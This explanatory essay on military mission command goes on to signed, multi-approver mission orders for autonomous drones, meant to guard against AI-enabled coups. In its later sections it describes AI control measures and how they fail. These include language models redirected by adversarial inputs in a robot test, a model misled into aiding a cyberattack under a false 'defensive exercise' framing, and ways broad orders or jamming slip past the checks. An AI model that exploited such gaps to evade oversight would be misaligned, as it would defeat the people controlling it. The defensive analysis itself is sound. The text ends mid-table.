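# Mission command and the central authorization of autonomous forces

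## What is mission command?

Mission command is a way of commanding armed forces in which a superior sets the purpose and limits of a mission and leaves subordinates to decide how to carry it out. Armies adopted it because battles change faster than headquarters can write orders. More recently, some writers have proposed that armed machines act only on orders that several people have approved, a rule that cryptographic signatures could enforce. They fear that a small group could otherwise use the machines to seize a country, since machines may not refuse an unlawful order as soldiers might. The rule would limit subordinates' freedom to decide, so an army that adopted it would have to reconcile it with mission command, which it teaches to every officer.

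Mission command is the U.S. Army's approach to command and control, which gives subordinates the power to make decisions and lets lower levels direct their own execution as far as the situation allows (*Mission Command*, ADP 6-0, 2019). Command and control is the older, broader term for the authority a commander exercises over assigned forces. In 2012 the Army replaced it with "mission command", and officers came to use the new term for a philosophy, a staff function and a set of headquarters systems. The 2019 manual separated the terms again, a change that *Combined Arms Center launches new mission command doctrine* (Stenson and Crisco, 2019) attributes to lessons learned since 2012. *The U.S. Army, Artificial Intelligence, and Mission Command* (Jensen and Kwon, 2025) still treats the 2019 edition as the outcome of the Army's long debate on the subject. The manual also implements NATO standardization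 agreement 2199 on the command and control of allied land forces.

### Intent, orders, initiative and trust

The Army lists seven principles of mission command: competence, mutual trust, shared understanding, commander's intent, mission orders, disciplined initiative and risk acceptance. Four of them do the most to determine who makes which decisions.

Commander's intent is a short statement of an operation's purpose and its end state, meaning the conditions that should hold when the fighting stops. Subordinates use it to act without further orders when the plan no longer fits, and it limits how far they may improvise once the operation begins. Commanders write it themselves. According to a rule of thumb in the U.S. Army manual, anything longer than a brief paragraph is probably too long, because soldiers two levels down have to remember it.

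A mission order specifies the result a commander wants but not how to achieve it. It uses the same five-paragraph format as any other Army order, but the commander includes only who, what, when, where and, most importantly, why, plus the minimum coordination needed to keep units out of each other's way. The amount of detail needed varies within a single operation. In an air assault, the flight and landing need precise timing, while the ground attack that follows needs much less detail.

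Disciplined initiative is a duty for subordinates. They follow the plan until they see that it no longer suits the situation, and then they act to achieve the commander's intent and report when they can. Before departing from the plan, they should consider whether the gain outweighs the disruption to everyone else and whether the action serves the higher commander's aims. If there is time, they call first. If they are unsure whether to call or to seize a fleeting opportunity, they should act, provided they stay within the intent. In ordinary operations, the Army also wants subordinates, as far as possible, to report what they are about to do and then do it unless the commander forbids it.

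Mission command is demanding for commanders, who can delegate authority but not responsibility and so must answer for their subordinates' decisions. Mutual trust makes this tolerable. Commanders give more latitude to subordinates whose competence they have seen, and subordinates take more initiative when they expect their commander to stand behind an honest mistake. That support does not extend to subordinates who act outside the commander's intent, endanger lives through poor judgment or keep repeating an error. Such trust takes months of shared training to build. Units assembled quickly in a large war have to rely on a weaker form of it, based on shared doctrine and professional vocabulary.

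### What an order fixes and what it leaves open

Here is an invented order from a brigade commander to one of her infantry battalions, a unit of several hundred soldiers. Its control measures are the explicit limits, such as boundaries, timings and restricted areas. The Army also uses "control measures" more widely, to cover whole orders and even laws. The order's rules of engagement define when, against whom and with what force the battalion may fight.

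| Part of the order | Wording | What the battalion commander may decide |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | The brigade must get its supply trucks over the River Sorn before the enemy's reserve arrives on Thursday. At the end, our trucks cross freely and enemy armour cannot reach the crossing. | How to serve this purpose if the rest of the order stops making sense. He cannot replace it with another. |
| Task | Seize the bridge at Harn by 0600 on Wednesday so that 1st Battalion can pass through you. | Route, formation, which company leads, whether to feint, when to start. |
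| Control measures | Stay east of the railway. Do not go beyond the ridge road until brigade clears it. No artillery into the hospital district. | How to use the ground inside the limits. To move a limit he asks. |
| Rules of engagement | Fire on people and vehicles you have identified as enemy forces, and in self-defence. Never fire on anyone who is surrendering. Shelling near inhabited buildings needs brigade's approval. | Whether to be stricter. He may not be looser. |

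Suppose that at three in the morning his scouts find the bridge already destroyed, and the enemy is jamming his radio. The task is now impossible, but its purpose is unchanged because the trucks still need a way across by Thursday. If there is a usable ford on his side of the railway, the doctrine clearly expects him to take it and tell brigade when the radio works again.

A ford on the far side of the railway is a harder case. The boundary is there partly to keep two battalions from shooting at each other, and the U.S. Army manual treats lines on the map as prescriptive and the boundary as the most important control measure. But the same doctrine obliges a subordinate to depart from orders when he cannot reach his commander and time is short. He should probably send a messenger to the neighbouring battalion and settle it there. None of this loosens the rules of engagement. Commanders at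 every level must see that their soldiers keep to them and to the law of war, and the subordinate could not use the purpose of his mission to justify shelling an inhabited village on his own authority.

The manual also gives a real example on a far larger scale. In March 1945 Major General J. Lawton Collins's corps was advancing to meet the U.S. Ninth Army at Paderborn and encircle the Ruhr, Germany's industrial heartland. German troops held the town strongly, and the commander of Collins's leading division was killed. Collins contacted the Ninth Army's commander and proposed meeting instead at Lippstadt, halfway between Paderborn and the Ninth Army's lead troops. The two forces linked up there on 1 April and trapped nearly 350,000 men. The commanders could change the meeting place within a day because both knew the purpose of the meeting.

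### Prussian origins, and the alternative

Mission command goes back to Prussia, whose army Napoleon defeated at Jena in 1806. Reformers such as Gerhard von Scharnhorst and August von Gneisenau, and later Helmuth von Moltke, looked for a way to command large armies over wide battlefields and concluded that commanders in the field often understood a battle better than the general staff did. Moltke, who became chief of that staff in 1857, held that no plan could be relied on past the first encounter with the enemy's main force, because each large battle created a new situation that someone on the spot had to respond to. He therefore issued only the most essential orders and left tactical detail to subordinates. He argued that a commander who keeps intervening takes on other people's work and soon has more than he can do. Prussia tried the method in its wars of 1864, 1866 and 1870, and the German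 army wrote it into its regulations in 1888 under the name *Auftragstaktik*, "mission tactics".

The reason is largely delay. An order that a staff drafts at noon, based on what scouts saw at ten, may reach a company at three. Under the American field regulations of 1905, officers were to avoid detailed instructions and stress the aim when an order would take long to arrive and things might change in the meantime. Jensen and Kwon warn against tracing the American version too neatly to Prussia. Civil War veterans combined Prussian methods with American tactics, generals after the Second World War studied how outnumbered German units fought on the Eastern Front, and a later generation looked to the armoured raids into Baghdad in 2003.

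Under detailed command, the alternative to mission command, the superior prescribes the method as well as the aim, and subordinates wait for permission before departing from the plan. The French army of 1940 fought more or less this way. Under its doctrine of "methodical battle", senior commanders carefully planned and synchronized artillery and movement, which depended on good communications, a clear view of events and an equally deliberate enemy. Between 10 and 20 May, the Germans repeatedly forced the French to make decisions faster than this system allowed.

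### Does delegated command fight better?

In *The Trouble with Mission Command*, Andrew Hill, a professor at the U.S. Army War College, and Heath Niemi, an Army colonel, argue that the Army has oversold delegation (Hill and Niemi, 2017). Joint doctrine, which covers all the American services, treats mission command as one way of commanding among several, but the Army made it a whole philosophy of command. As a result, they argue, Army officers assume from the start that they should delegate as much as possible and never learn to ask who should have control. In their view, it should be whoever best understands the situation and can still decide in time, which may be a battalion commander at the front or a staff officer far from it.

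Hill and Niemi also dispute the Army's claim that the patterns of military history favour mission command. They cite the Macedonian phalanx and the Roman maniple, formations that would have fallen apart if the men in them had made independent decisions, and Maurice of Orange and Gustavus Adolphus, who won battles by bringing massed musketeers under tighter control. They concede that technology has favoured delegation in recent times, but argue that over a longer span it has favoured both delegation and tighter control.

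Hill and Niemi also dispute the reasoning behind mission command. Its advocates argue that the person on the spot should decide because war is unpredictable, the faster decision usually wins, and distant headquarters cannot see the situation clearly. Hill and Niemi agree that war is unpredictable, but they point out that a quick bad decision is still bad (their example is Custer at the Little Bighorn) and that a commander can also win by slowing the war down, as Fabius did against Hannibal. Sensors, they observe, now give a distant headquarters a picture that may be better than the one at the front, especially of things that human senses cannot detect, such as radio signals. They add that good judgment remains rare at every rank, so delegation leaves many decisions to officers of middling ability. They expect automation to strengthen these arguments, because machines that fight as a coordinated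 system will act too fast for a local officer to correct them usefully, and meaningful control will move up the hierarchy.

The 2019 manual came out two years later and kept the sentence about the patterns of military history almost word for word. It contains no direct reply to Hill and Niemi. The closest it comes is in its treatment of levels of control, where the U.S. Army accepts that the right amount of delegation varies with the enemy, the risk, the rules of engagement and the trust and training of the unit. Crossing a river under fire calls for central control, while a pursuit calls for very little. The manual even includes an unflattering example from the German march through the Ardennes in 1940, when some subordinate commanders disregarded their assigned routes and risked disrupting the whole column. By the second morning General von Kleist was threatening offenders with the death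 penalty.

This partly answers the criticism. The Army agrees that control should sometimes be tight, but it still tells commanders to allow the greatest freedom that acceptable risk permits, and Hill and Niemi object to that default. Much of the remaining disagreement depends on whether communications survive. A headquarters with an excellent view of the battle cannot use it if the enemy has cut the link to the troops, and the Army tells commanders to assume disruption. Hill and Niemi list poor communications and the need for speed as reasons to delegate decisions, and strategic risk as a reason to centralize them. They were writing about combat, but the strategic risk would be very high for a force able to seize a capital.

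Both sides argue from chosen battles, and a reader could assemble a list to support either. Berntsen, Hürlimann and Kern (2026), in *Emerging Disruptive Technologies And Mission Command Principles*, try to be more systematic about one short period. They score selected American doctrines, technologies and operations from 1989 to 1993 on a three-step scale, tracking technology as both a hindrance and a help to mission command. They read the Army's 1993 revision of its main operations manual as a correction in favour of mission command. The revision is evidence of what the Army came to believe, but it doesn't show whether units with more latitude won more often. The Army's leaders still value speed. In the foreword to the U.S. Army's *How the Army Fights* (2026), General Christopher LaNeve, the vice chief of staff, writes that constant observation and growing lethality are shrinking the time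 for decisions.

### Approving a mission and approving an attack

An autonomous force is a group of armed machines that can carry out a mission, including choosing and attacking targets, without a human decision at each step. Jensen and Kwon imagine a soldier stating the commander's intent to such a swarm, though whether a machine can be a subordinate in the doctrine's sense is a separate question. Suppose the brigade on the Sorn sends 200 armed drones instead of its battalion to destroy any enemy armour within five kilometres of the bridge.

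One way to keep people in charge is attack approval, in which an operator confirms or refuses each target the drones propose. This requires a working link for as long as the drones fight, and enough operators to keep up. If the drones find 90 vehicles in an hour, a single operator has 40 seconds for each.

Mission approval happens earlier and far less often. Before launch, an authorized person decides that this force may go to this place for this purpose, and the machines then pick their own targets within those terms. A mission checkpoint is a required approval of this kind, and any substantial change to the mission requires a new one. A human battalion also moves only on a superior's order, but the checkpoint makes the machines unable to start without approval. In the proposals meant to prevent coups, several people must give that approval. This requirement is in some tension with the Army's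 principle of unity of command, which puts every mission under one responsible commander.

Mission approval and attack approval can prevent different wrongs. An operator who checks each target might save a bus that the software mistook for a troop carrier, which the people who approved the mission hours earlier could not have done. But if a general sends the drones against his own parliament and picks the operators himself, attack approval protects nobody, whereas a checkpoint with independent approvers might stop the drones from taking off. An army could require either kind of approval or both, and "human in the loop" can mean any of these arrangements.

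Checkpoints conflict with mission command in the case of the destroyed bridge. A human battalion that hears nothing from brigade may take the ford, because the doctrine lets subordinates act on the purpose of an order and asks them to do so when the plan fails. If moving to the ford counts as a substantial change of mission, drones behind a checkpoint would have to wait until the required people higher up had approved the change with digital signatures, which the drones verify before acting, even if the enemy's reserve were already on the road. Advocates of checkpoints want that wait, because a dishonest commander could use the same latitude to move on the capital. How often the drones would have to stop depends on how broadly the approvers had worded the original order.

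## How would a cryptographically signed mission order for autonomous forces work?

The proposal to require several approvers for armed machines comes from *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a paper from Forethought, a research organization that studies the effects of advanced AI. The paper argues that no one person should control too many fully autonomous weapons, and sketches two ways to prevent this. An army could keep its chain of command and put each junior officer in charge of a small group of machines, so that a general could move a large force only by going through those officers. Or it could let a large group of machines fight as one force but require several people to approve the group's orders, with more approvers for larger changes of strategic objective. A court might also be able to veto unlawful orders. To guard against machines whose makers have given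 them hidden loyalties, the paper also calls for a hard-coded remote off-switch under human control, which would work even if the AI's training had gone wrong.

All of this takes up about a page of an appendix, and Davidson and colleagues stress that they are unsure which rules would work best. They do not describe any cryptography. Forethought's 2026 post *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* adds little detail. It calls for more work on limits to the autonomous force that one person may command, multi-party authorization, and geofencing (software that keeps a machine inside a mapped area).

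Researchers have designed many of the parts of a signed mission order. *AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026) describes a signed mission for civil robots, such as a machine that carries medicine round a hospital. *Information-Theoretic Threshold Designated-Verifier Digital Signatures for Resource-Constrained Devices* (Wright, Abadi and Puthoor, 2026) describes a way for several controllers to jointly sign instructions to a fleet of drones, with search and rescue as its example. Nobody seems to have published a design that combines such parts into an order for an armed force. Any step-by-step account of a signed mission order is therefore a reconstruction, and an army might build one differently.

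### Writing the envelope

The brigade on the Sorn wants to send 200 drones against enemy armour near the bridge at Harn. A battalion commander can read "enemy armour cannot reach the crossing" and work out what that allows, but a simple checking program cannot. The order therefore has to state its envelope, meaning the places, times, target types, numbers of machines and actions it permits, in fields that a program can compare with what a drone is about to do. Chepuri and Srivastava give their robot missions thirteen fields. The main ones, adapted to the drones at Harn, might look like this.

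| Field | Value in the order | What each drone checks |
|---|---|---|
| Number and version | Harn-7, version 1 | It has not already finished this order, and no newer version has replaced it. |
| Machines | Serial numbers of 200 drones | Its own number is on the list. |
| Place | Within 5 km of the bridge, east of the railway, outside the hospital district | Its own position and the target's are both inside. |
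| Time | Wednesday, 0400 to 1000 | Its clock reads a time in this period. |
| Targets | Tanks and other armoured vehicles | Its recognition software gives the target one of these labels. |
| Actions and limits | Fly, observe, attack; one munition per drone | The next action is on the list and within the limit. |
| Conditions | No attack if position is uncertain by more than 100 metres | Its navigation system reports a smaller error. |
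| Approval | Any three of five named key holders | The signatures satisfy the rule. |

The commander's intent can stay in the order as text, but no drone can check its actions against it. Chepuri and Srivastava likewise keep the operator's original sentence so that people can later see what the operator meant, but only the structured fields control the robot. The intent, which a human battalion falls back on, therefore has no effect on what the machines may do.

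Some limits need rewording before a machine can enforce them without a radio link. A drone that cannot communicate with the others cannot count them, so a cap of 200 machines has to become a list of 200 serial numbers, and a cap of 200 attacks has to become one attack per drone. Because the order lists specific machines, a brigade that loses 30 drones on the way needs a new order to send replacements.

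The checks are only as reliable as the drone's measurements. Chepuri and Srivastava note that a robot whose navigation places it in Room 101 when it is in Room 103 will pass a correct check and act in the wrong room. At Harn, someone who fed the drones false satellite signals could in principle make them mistake another town for the area round the bridge, without forging a signature. The target field also depends on recognition software, which may label a tractor as a tank.

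Before anyone signs, a program converts the order's fields into a sequence of bytes, so that the same order always produces the same sequence. A hash function then reduces the sequence to a short fingerprint, which the signers sign. Changing one digit of a coordinate produces a very different fingerprint, and nobody can feasibly find a different order with the same fingerprint.

Chepuri and Srivastava allow a language model to draft the fields from an operator's request, but fixed rules check the draft and the operator confirms it. If the request is ambiguous ("bring the package to the office"), the operator must first specify which package and which office. In a military version, every key holder (each person whose signature counts toward approving an order) would need to check the fields with the same care. The machines obey the fields, so a key holder who reads only the commander's covering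 note has not reviewed the order.

### Collecting the signatures

A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The signer keeps a private key, which is a long secret number, and gives out a matching public key. The signer's device combines the private key with the message's fingerprint to make a signature. Anyone with the public key can check that this private key signed exactly this message, but they can't use the public key to sign anything.

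A threshold rule makes an order valid only if at least m of n key holders sign it, for example three of five. In the simplest version, each drone stores all five public keys and checks that the order has signatures from at least three different key holders. The signatures leave a record of who approved the order.

The alternative is a threshold signature, in which the five hold shares of one signing key. Adi Shamir's method for splitting a secret shows why three shares can be enough when two are useless. The secret number is the height of a parabola at zero, and each of the five gets a different point on the curve. Any three points determine the parabola, and therefore the secret. Infinitely many parabolas pass through any two points, one for every possible secret.

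Connolly, Komlo and colleagues (2024), in *The Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST) Protocol for Two-Round Schnorr Signatures*, specify how the members of such a group can sign without ever putting the key back together. A coordinator chooses which members take part. In the first round, each member's device generates fresh random numbers and sends out commitments that fix the numbers without revealing them. In the second round, each device uses its share of the key to compute part of a signature, and the coordinator combines the parts. The result looks like an ordinary signature from one signer. A drone that can already check Ed25519 signatures, a common type, can check this one too, with a single stored public key.

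That saves space, but the finished signature does not show which three members took part, so an army that wanted to hold approvers to account would have to record their names separately. If the officer who wants the order also coordinates the signing, he can choose the three members most likely to agree. Connolly and colleagues do not specify how a group creates its key, except in an appendix that describes a trusted dealer who makes the key and hands out the shares. A dealer who kept a copy could sign any order alone. Wright and colleagues offer one version of their scheme with a dealer and one without.

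These methods are usable but not yet settled standards. The FROST specification is labeled informational and "not a standard". The U.S. National Institute of Standards and Technology issued a formal call for threshold schemes in January 2026 (Brandão and Peralta (2026), in *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes*). Its page on the call lists 24 preview talks between 30 September and 13 October 2026. NIST requires teams to take part in this preview stage before submitting a full package.

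The arithmetic is quick enough for small machines. On a Raspberry Pi 4, a cheap single-board computer, Wright and colleagues report typical times of up to 80 milliseconds for a signer and about 150 for a drone checking the result. Their slowest configuration took 232 milliseconds and about two seconds, respectively. In their comparison with a threshold version of ML-DSA, a signature standard meant to resist quantum computers, their scheme took a similar time to sign for small groups and about half as long for large ones. However, each drone needs secret checking data in advance, and that data typically works for only one message, so a drone could run out on a long deployment.

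A thief who steals enough private keys can satisfy any rule that counts signatures. *Threshold Authorization Without Threshold Signatures* (2026) describes a second check. Each member who signs also computes a value from their share of a separate secret, and at least the threshold number of these values must be combined to make a seal for that particular operation. A thief who has only the signing keys cannot make the seal. This protection works only if members keep their seal shares somewhere the thief has not also reached, so key holders would probably need two devices.

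### What three of five buys

Suppose each of five key holders independently has a 0.1 probability of being corrupt, meaning willing to approve an illegal order. An illegal order goes through if three or more are corrupt. The chance of exactly three is 10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² = 0.0081, since there are ten ways to choose three people out of five. The chance of exactly four is 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 = 0.00045, and the chance of all five is 0.00001. The total is 0.00856, or about one in 117. With a single commander, the chance would be one in ten.

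A lawful order stalls if fewer than three of the five key holders are available, which means that three or more are absent. If each is absent with probability 0.1, again independently, the chance of this is also 0.00856. The two figures match because blocking an order takes n − m + 1 people, which is three when there are five holders and a threshold of three. Under other rules, the number needed to block an order can differ from the threshold.

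| Rule | Chance of a corrupt quorum | Chance that absence blocks the order |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 3 | 0.028 | 0.028 |
| 3 of 3 | 0.001 | 0.271 |
| 3 of 5 | 0.0086 | 0.0086 |
| 4 of 5 | 0.0005 | 0.081 |
| 5 of 5 | 0.00001 | 0.410 |

The International Association for Cryptologic Research ran into this problem in its 2025 online election. It divided the decryption key among three trustees and required all three to decrypt the result, so that no two could collude. Schneier on Security's *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* reports that one trustee lost his key, which made the votes unreadable, and the association annulled the election. It then moved to a two-of-three rule, according to Slashdot's *Cryptographers Cancel Election Results After Losing Decryption Key* (2025). If each trustee independently has an illustrative 10% chance of being unavailable and a 10% chance of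 being corrupt, that change cuts the chance of a blocked result from 27% to 2.8% but raises the chance of a corrupt quorum from 0.1% to 2.8%.

The two 3-of-5 figures are equal but measure different risks. People who are corrupt this month will probably be corrupt next month, so the chance of a corrupt panel applies roughly once for each set of key holders. The risk that too many key holders are absent recurs with every order, so over 100 orders the chance that at least one stalls is about 58%.

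The calculation also leaves out key holders who are present but refuse to sign a lawful order. If each key holder is absent with probability 0.1 and, when present, refuses with probability 0.1, each signs with probability 0.81, and about 5% of lawful orders stall.

The weakest assumption here is that the key holders are corrupted independently. If there is a 1% chance that a shared cause, such as a flaw in the model of signing device they all use, corrupts all five at once, the chance of a corrupt quorum rises to about 1.8%, more than twice the original figure. Five key holders chosen by one person may have far more in common than their signing devices.

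Armies may also want senior officers' signatures to carry more weight. Wright and colleagues mention that a threshold scheme can do this by giving important signers extra shares. If one of the five holds two shares and the threshold stays at three, that officer needs only one accomplice. The chance of a corrupt quorum rises from 0.0086 to about 0.038, while the chance that absence blocks an order falls only from 0.0086 to 0.005. An army that weights signatures by rank therefore loses much of the scheme's protection against corrupt officers.

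### Checking the order on board

Drones already check signatures on commands, though in a way that would not suit a mission order. MAVLink is a protocol that many drones and ground stations use to exchange messages. As MAVLink's *Message Signing (Authentication)* explains, the drone and the ground station share a 32-byte secret. The sender hashes the secret together with the message and a timestamp, and attaches the first 48 bits of the result. The receiver repeats the calculation and checks that the bits match. Because the secret is shared, anyone who can check a message can also sign one. If a whole fleet used the same secret, an enemy who extracted it from one captured drone could command the rest.

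Public-key signatures avoid this because a captured drone contains only public keys. The scheme of Wright and colleagues does put secret data on each drone, but they designed it to remain secure even if an attacker obtains the secret data from up to half the fleet.

In the reconstruction, a technician loads the public keys, the threshold rule and the signed order before launch, so a drone needs no radio link to check them. It would go through these steps, which follow the checking procedure in AuthGuard-R:

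1. Confirm that at least three valid signatures from different key holders cover exactly this order.
2. Confirm that every field has the expected format and that the order has not expired.
3. Look up the order's number in an on-board register and stop if the order is complete, cancelled or superseded.
4. Confirm that the drone's own serial number is on the list.
5. Before each action, compare the action with every field of the envelope and refuse it if any one field fails.
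6. If the action belongs to a class that needs more approval, wait for that approval.
7. Record the decision.

In the sixth step, larger changes need approval from more people. Chepuri and Srivastava set the number of approvals according to a risk score, with one for routine actions, two for riskier ones and a full t-of-n quorum for the most dangerous, such as disabling a safety interlock. Each approval covers a particular action in a particular version of the mission, so permission to enter one restricted room does not cover the others. For the drones, moving 500 metres along the river might need one signature and crossing the railway three. New approvals can reach a drone in mid-flight only where it has a working radio link.

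Anyone who can replace the public keys on board a drone can choose who approves its missions. PX4, an open-source autopilot, shows how easily this could happen. According to PX4's *MAVLink Message Signing*, signing is off by default, the secret key is stored in a file on the drone's memory card, and removing the card turns signing off. This may be reasonable for a hobbyist worried about strangers sending radio commands, since a stranger would need physical access to the drone to disable signing. But people planning a coup would probably already have that access. A military version would have to keep the public keys in tamper-resistant hardware and accept new ones only when a quorum of the existing key holders signs the change.

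### Expiry, replay and revocation

An attacker who cannot forge an order may still record a genuine one and send it again later, which is called a replay attack. The expiry time prevents this after Wednesday morning. Before then, the drone relies on its register, which uses each order's unique random number to mark the order as used once the mission ends. Chepuri and Srivastava warn that this fails if someone can restore the register to an earlier state, for example by resetting the drone's memory. The old order then looks new, and its signature is still valid. They recommend stable storage, a counter that can only go up, or a trusted remote record.

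Existing drones have this problem. PX4 saves the latest timestamp to the memory card only when the drone shuts down properly, and most operators just pull the battery. The stored time then reverts to the day someone last installed the secret key. Under MAVLink's rules, a drone without a reliable clock should start from the later of its stored time and its clock time, then update when it receives satellite time. A drone that starts up while satellite signals are jammed could therefore accept old commands that it should reject. A drone whose clock runs slow will also keep treating an order as valid after it has expired.

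Cancelling an order early is harder than letting it expire. Suppose the brigade learns at 0500 that refugees are crossing at Harn. Someone has to send a signed cancellation, and the drones will not receive it if the enemy is jamming. The off-switch that Davidson and colleagues want would have the same problem if it works by radio. The problem would be worse in a coup, because the plotters themselves could block the signal.

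The army could instead make permission lapse unless someone renews it. With a half-hour lease, the drones stop attacking half an hour after the last renewal they received, so they can fight on for at most 30 minutes after the approvers decide to stop them. But an enemy who jams them for 30 minutes also stops them. With a six-hour lease, the enemy would have to jam them for up to six hours, but the approvers could be unable to stop a jammed force for just as long. A longer lease therefore makes the force harder to stop by jamming and harder to recall. Renewals every half hour would also occupy three key holders all morning, so an army might let a single officer renew an order that a quorum has approved, since a renewal cannot widen the order.

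Canceling a mission could require fewer signatures than authorizing one, because stopping seems safer than starting. But if any one of the five key holders could cancel, a single corrupt holder could disarm the brigade in the middle of a battle. If each holder has the same 0.1 chance of being corrupt, the chance that at least one is corrupt is 41%. Requiring two signatures would lower the risk to 8%, the chance that at least two are corrupt.

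A court veto is similarly hard to enforce, because a drone with no link cannot tell whether the court has since vetoed its order. The machines can enforce a veto only if they wait for a fixed period with a working link before acting, or if the court has to sign a statement that it does not object. Requiring that signature would in effect make the court a key holder, and a judge would have to be available at all hours.

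### A monitor outside the AI

These checks offer little protection if the AI that flies the drone also decides whether to apply them. Chepuri and Srivastava treat the language model that plans a robot's movements as untrusted. The model may propose any action, but a small fixed program compares each proposal with the signed mission, and a separate safety check looks for physical hazards. The robot moves only if the proposal passes both checks. Text that the robot's camera reads can inform a plan but cannot change a signed field, so a printed notice that deliveries now go to Station 103 does not alter a mission to Station 101. At Harn, the same rule would stop an enemy from redirecting the drones with a painted sign or a fake radio message.

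In a first test, two language models were given 240 adversarial inputs meant to redirect a robot. The models went along with 109 of them, and the checking program rejected all 109 resulting actions, as one would expect from a program that compares a proposed room number with a signed one. The paper calls the results preliminary. The test shows that the models were easy to mislead, which supports keeping the check outside them. It does not show that the check would work on a moving machine with faulty sensors, since the system has not yet been run on a robot or in a full simulator.

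Burak Oktenli, an independent researcher on autonomous systems, argues for the same separation in a 2026 article for the Modern War Institute at West Point. He cites a cyberattack that an AI developer disclosed in November 2025. State-linked attackers got a model to do most of the work in the attack on about thirty organizations by presenting the operation as an authorized defensive exercise. Oktenli concludes that whoever controls a model's inputs can get around any restraint inside the model. He therefore argues that the binding check on permission should sit outside the model at the point of action, preferably in hardware that the model does not control.

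He also proposes that the machine hold for a limited time before a serious action and abort if authorization has not arrived by then. It could reposition or gather more sensor data on its own, but a strike near protected civilian buildings would need a person's explicit consent. The machine would hand more decisions to people whenever its inputs became less trustworthy. An operator would see only four possible outcomes: the machine acts, refers the matter to a person, holds or aborts.

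This rule requires consent to each strike, which is attack approval, so a jammed drone would abort. Oktenli also addresses a different threat from Forethought's. He wants a machine to obey its commander even when an enemy tries to mislead it. His monitor would carry out a disloyal commander's orders just as reliably, unless the authority it enforces had to come from several people, as signed mission orders would require.

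Oktenli objects that many harmless actions can add up to a harmful one, which checking each action separately will miss. This objection applies to the seven steps above. AuthGuard-R partly addresses it by recording what a robot has already done, so an action permitted before a delivery may be forbidden after it. But each robot keeps only its own record. Two hundred drones could each take up a permitted position and together surround a town, and no single monitor would detect a violation.

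Pentagon Directive 3000.09 requires commanders to exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force. Oktenli objects that it provides no mechanism to ensure this. The text may since have changed. *Trump's AI mandate*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, reports that President Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its rule on autonomy in weapons.

### Losing and regaining permission

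In another 2026 article for the Modern War Institute, Oktenli considers a drone that has rightly reduced its own permissions and stopped attacking because its link has dropped, satellite navigation is unreliable and smoke obscures its cameras. The drone then gets one clean position reading. If the software restores full permission as soon as a single measurement improves, an enemy can switch the drone's weapons on and off with short bursts of jamming, which take fewer resources than continuous jamming and are harder to locate.

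He proposes that a drone's permissions narrow immediately when any mandatory condition is lost, and return slowly. Engineers already design thermostats and other controls not to switch rapidly back and forth around a threshold, and he wants the same for weapons. Regaining permissions would take good readings over some period, confirmation from an independent sensor, fresh input from an operator, or a mixture. He leaves the figures open because a short-range defence against a mass attack needs a faster recovery than a munition circling near civilians. Each restored permission would also be tied to the evidence that justified it, and would lapse if the target track or the software version changed before the drone fired.

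At Harn, the key holders would sign an envelope setting the widest permissions the drones could ever have, and the drones would move between those and narrower ones as conditions changed. No sensor report could take them outside the envelope. The recovery rule would have to be signed too, since a commander who could edit it without the key holders could set the waiting time to zero.

Oktenli anticipates the reply that an enemy will simply jam continuously and create a safe zone. He argues that leaving permissions unchanged would turn uncertainty into permission to shoot, and he suggests deciding before the mission what a degraded drone may still do. It might navigate, watch, track a target or relay data, and it might still attack some kinds of target if several independent sensors on board agree. This is sensible, but it only partly answers the objection. A drone that can only watch will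 not stop the enemy's reserve from reaching the river, and the more targets it may still attack while jammed, the more it depends on its own recognition software. Neither of his articles reports a working system. He proposes requirements that testers could apply, for example by plotting a weapon's permissions minute by minute while they jam it.

### Keeping a record

Each drone should record what it did and which check allowed it. Chepuri and Srivastava chain the records together. Each new fingerprint covers both the new entry and the previous fingerprint, so anyone who alters the record of 0512 changes every fingerprint after it. Someone could still replace the entire log, so the system regularly signs the latest fingerprint or deposits it with an outside service. The interval between deposits determines how much history can disappear unnoticed. A jammed drone cannot deposit anything, and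 a destroyed one takes its last entries with it. Forethought wants legislation requiring comprehensive logs of government AI use, with automatic reports of suspicious behaviour to oversight bodies. Legislators could obtain the approvals more easily than the drones' logs, since the key holders' devices can keep copies that are safe from losses at the front.

### What a valid signature proves

If the drones at Harn accept an order, its signatures establish that at least three of the five private keys were used to sign it and that nobody has changed a field since. If each key produces a separate signature, they also show which keys were used. They cannot show that the owners used the keys themselves or did so willingly.

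A valid signature also does not show that an order is lawful or sensible. Chepuri and Srivastava prove that a robot will never act outside the signed mission if their checking program works correctly and nobody breaks the cryptography. They add that the proof does not make the mission a good one, and that an authorized person can still sign a harmful order. The signed limits can be too broad. If three key holders approve attacks on "hostile forces" anywhere in the country until further notice, the order will pass every drone's checks.

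## How much does a broadly worded order constrain an autonomous force?

An order to attack "hostile forces" anywhere in the country barely constrains the drones, because it permits almost everything. The approval requirement exists to prevent acts such as surrounding parliament or shooting demonstrators. The drones refuse any act their order doesn't permit, but a harmful act that it does permit goes ahead with valid signatures. If the order is broad enough to permit every act the requirement is meant to prevent, the requirement prevents none of them.

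When nobody has signed an order, A is empty and the drones stay on the ground. This is the scheme's strongest protection, so plotters would be unlikely to ask for a coup by name. A key holder who would never approve "arrest the cabinet" might approve "protect government buildings during the unrest", and the drones could then do much the same things. The 0.86% chance of a corrupt quorum in the earlier three-of-five example doesn't include this risk, because honest key holders might sign an order that is too broad. If they would do so in one crisis out of twenty, a disloyal commander would have a 5% chance of getting such an order, nearly six times his chance of finding three corrupt signers.

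The boundary of A is often unclear. If an order allows attacks on "hostile" vehicles near a bridge, the key holders may have only enemy tanks in mind, while the recognition software also classifies a farmer's lorry as hostile because it drives towards the drones at speed. The machines then apply a wider A than the key holders intended. A careful key holder would have to judge the order by the worst act it would allow under the widest reading the machines might apply.

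H can also change after the signing, while the signed limits stay the same. An attack on a tank at the crossing may be lawful at four in the morning and unlawful at five, when refugees have filled the road around it.

### One mission in four wordings

Suppose the capital also lies on the Sorn, and a general asks for the 200 drones during a week of rioting. He could word the order in very different ways.

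| Order | What a drone can verify | What it has to interpret |
|---|---|---|
| Observe the Mint Bridge until 18:00. | Its position, its clock, and that its weapons stay off. | What is worth reporting. |
| Stop armoured vehicles from crossing the Mint Bridge until 18:00. | Its position, its clock, whether a vehicle is on the bridge, how many munitions it has used. | Whether the vehicle is armoured, whether the driver means to cross, and whether to warn, block or fire. |
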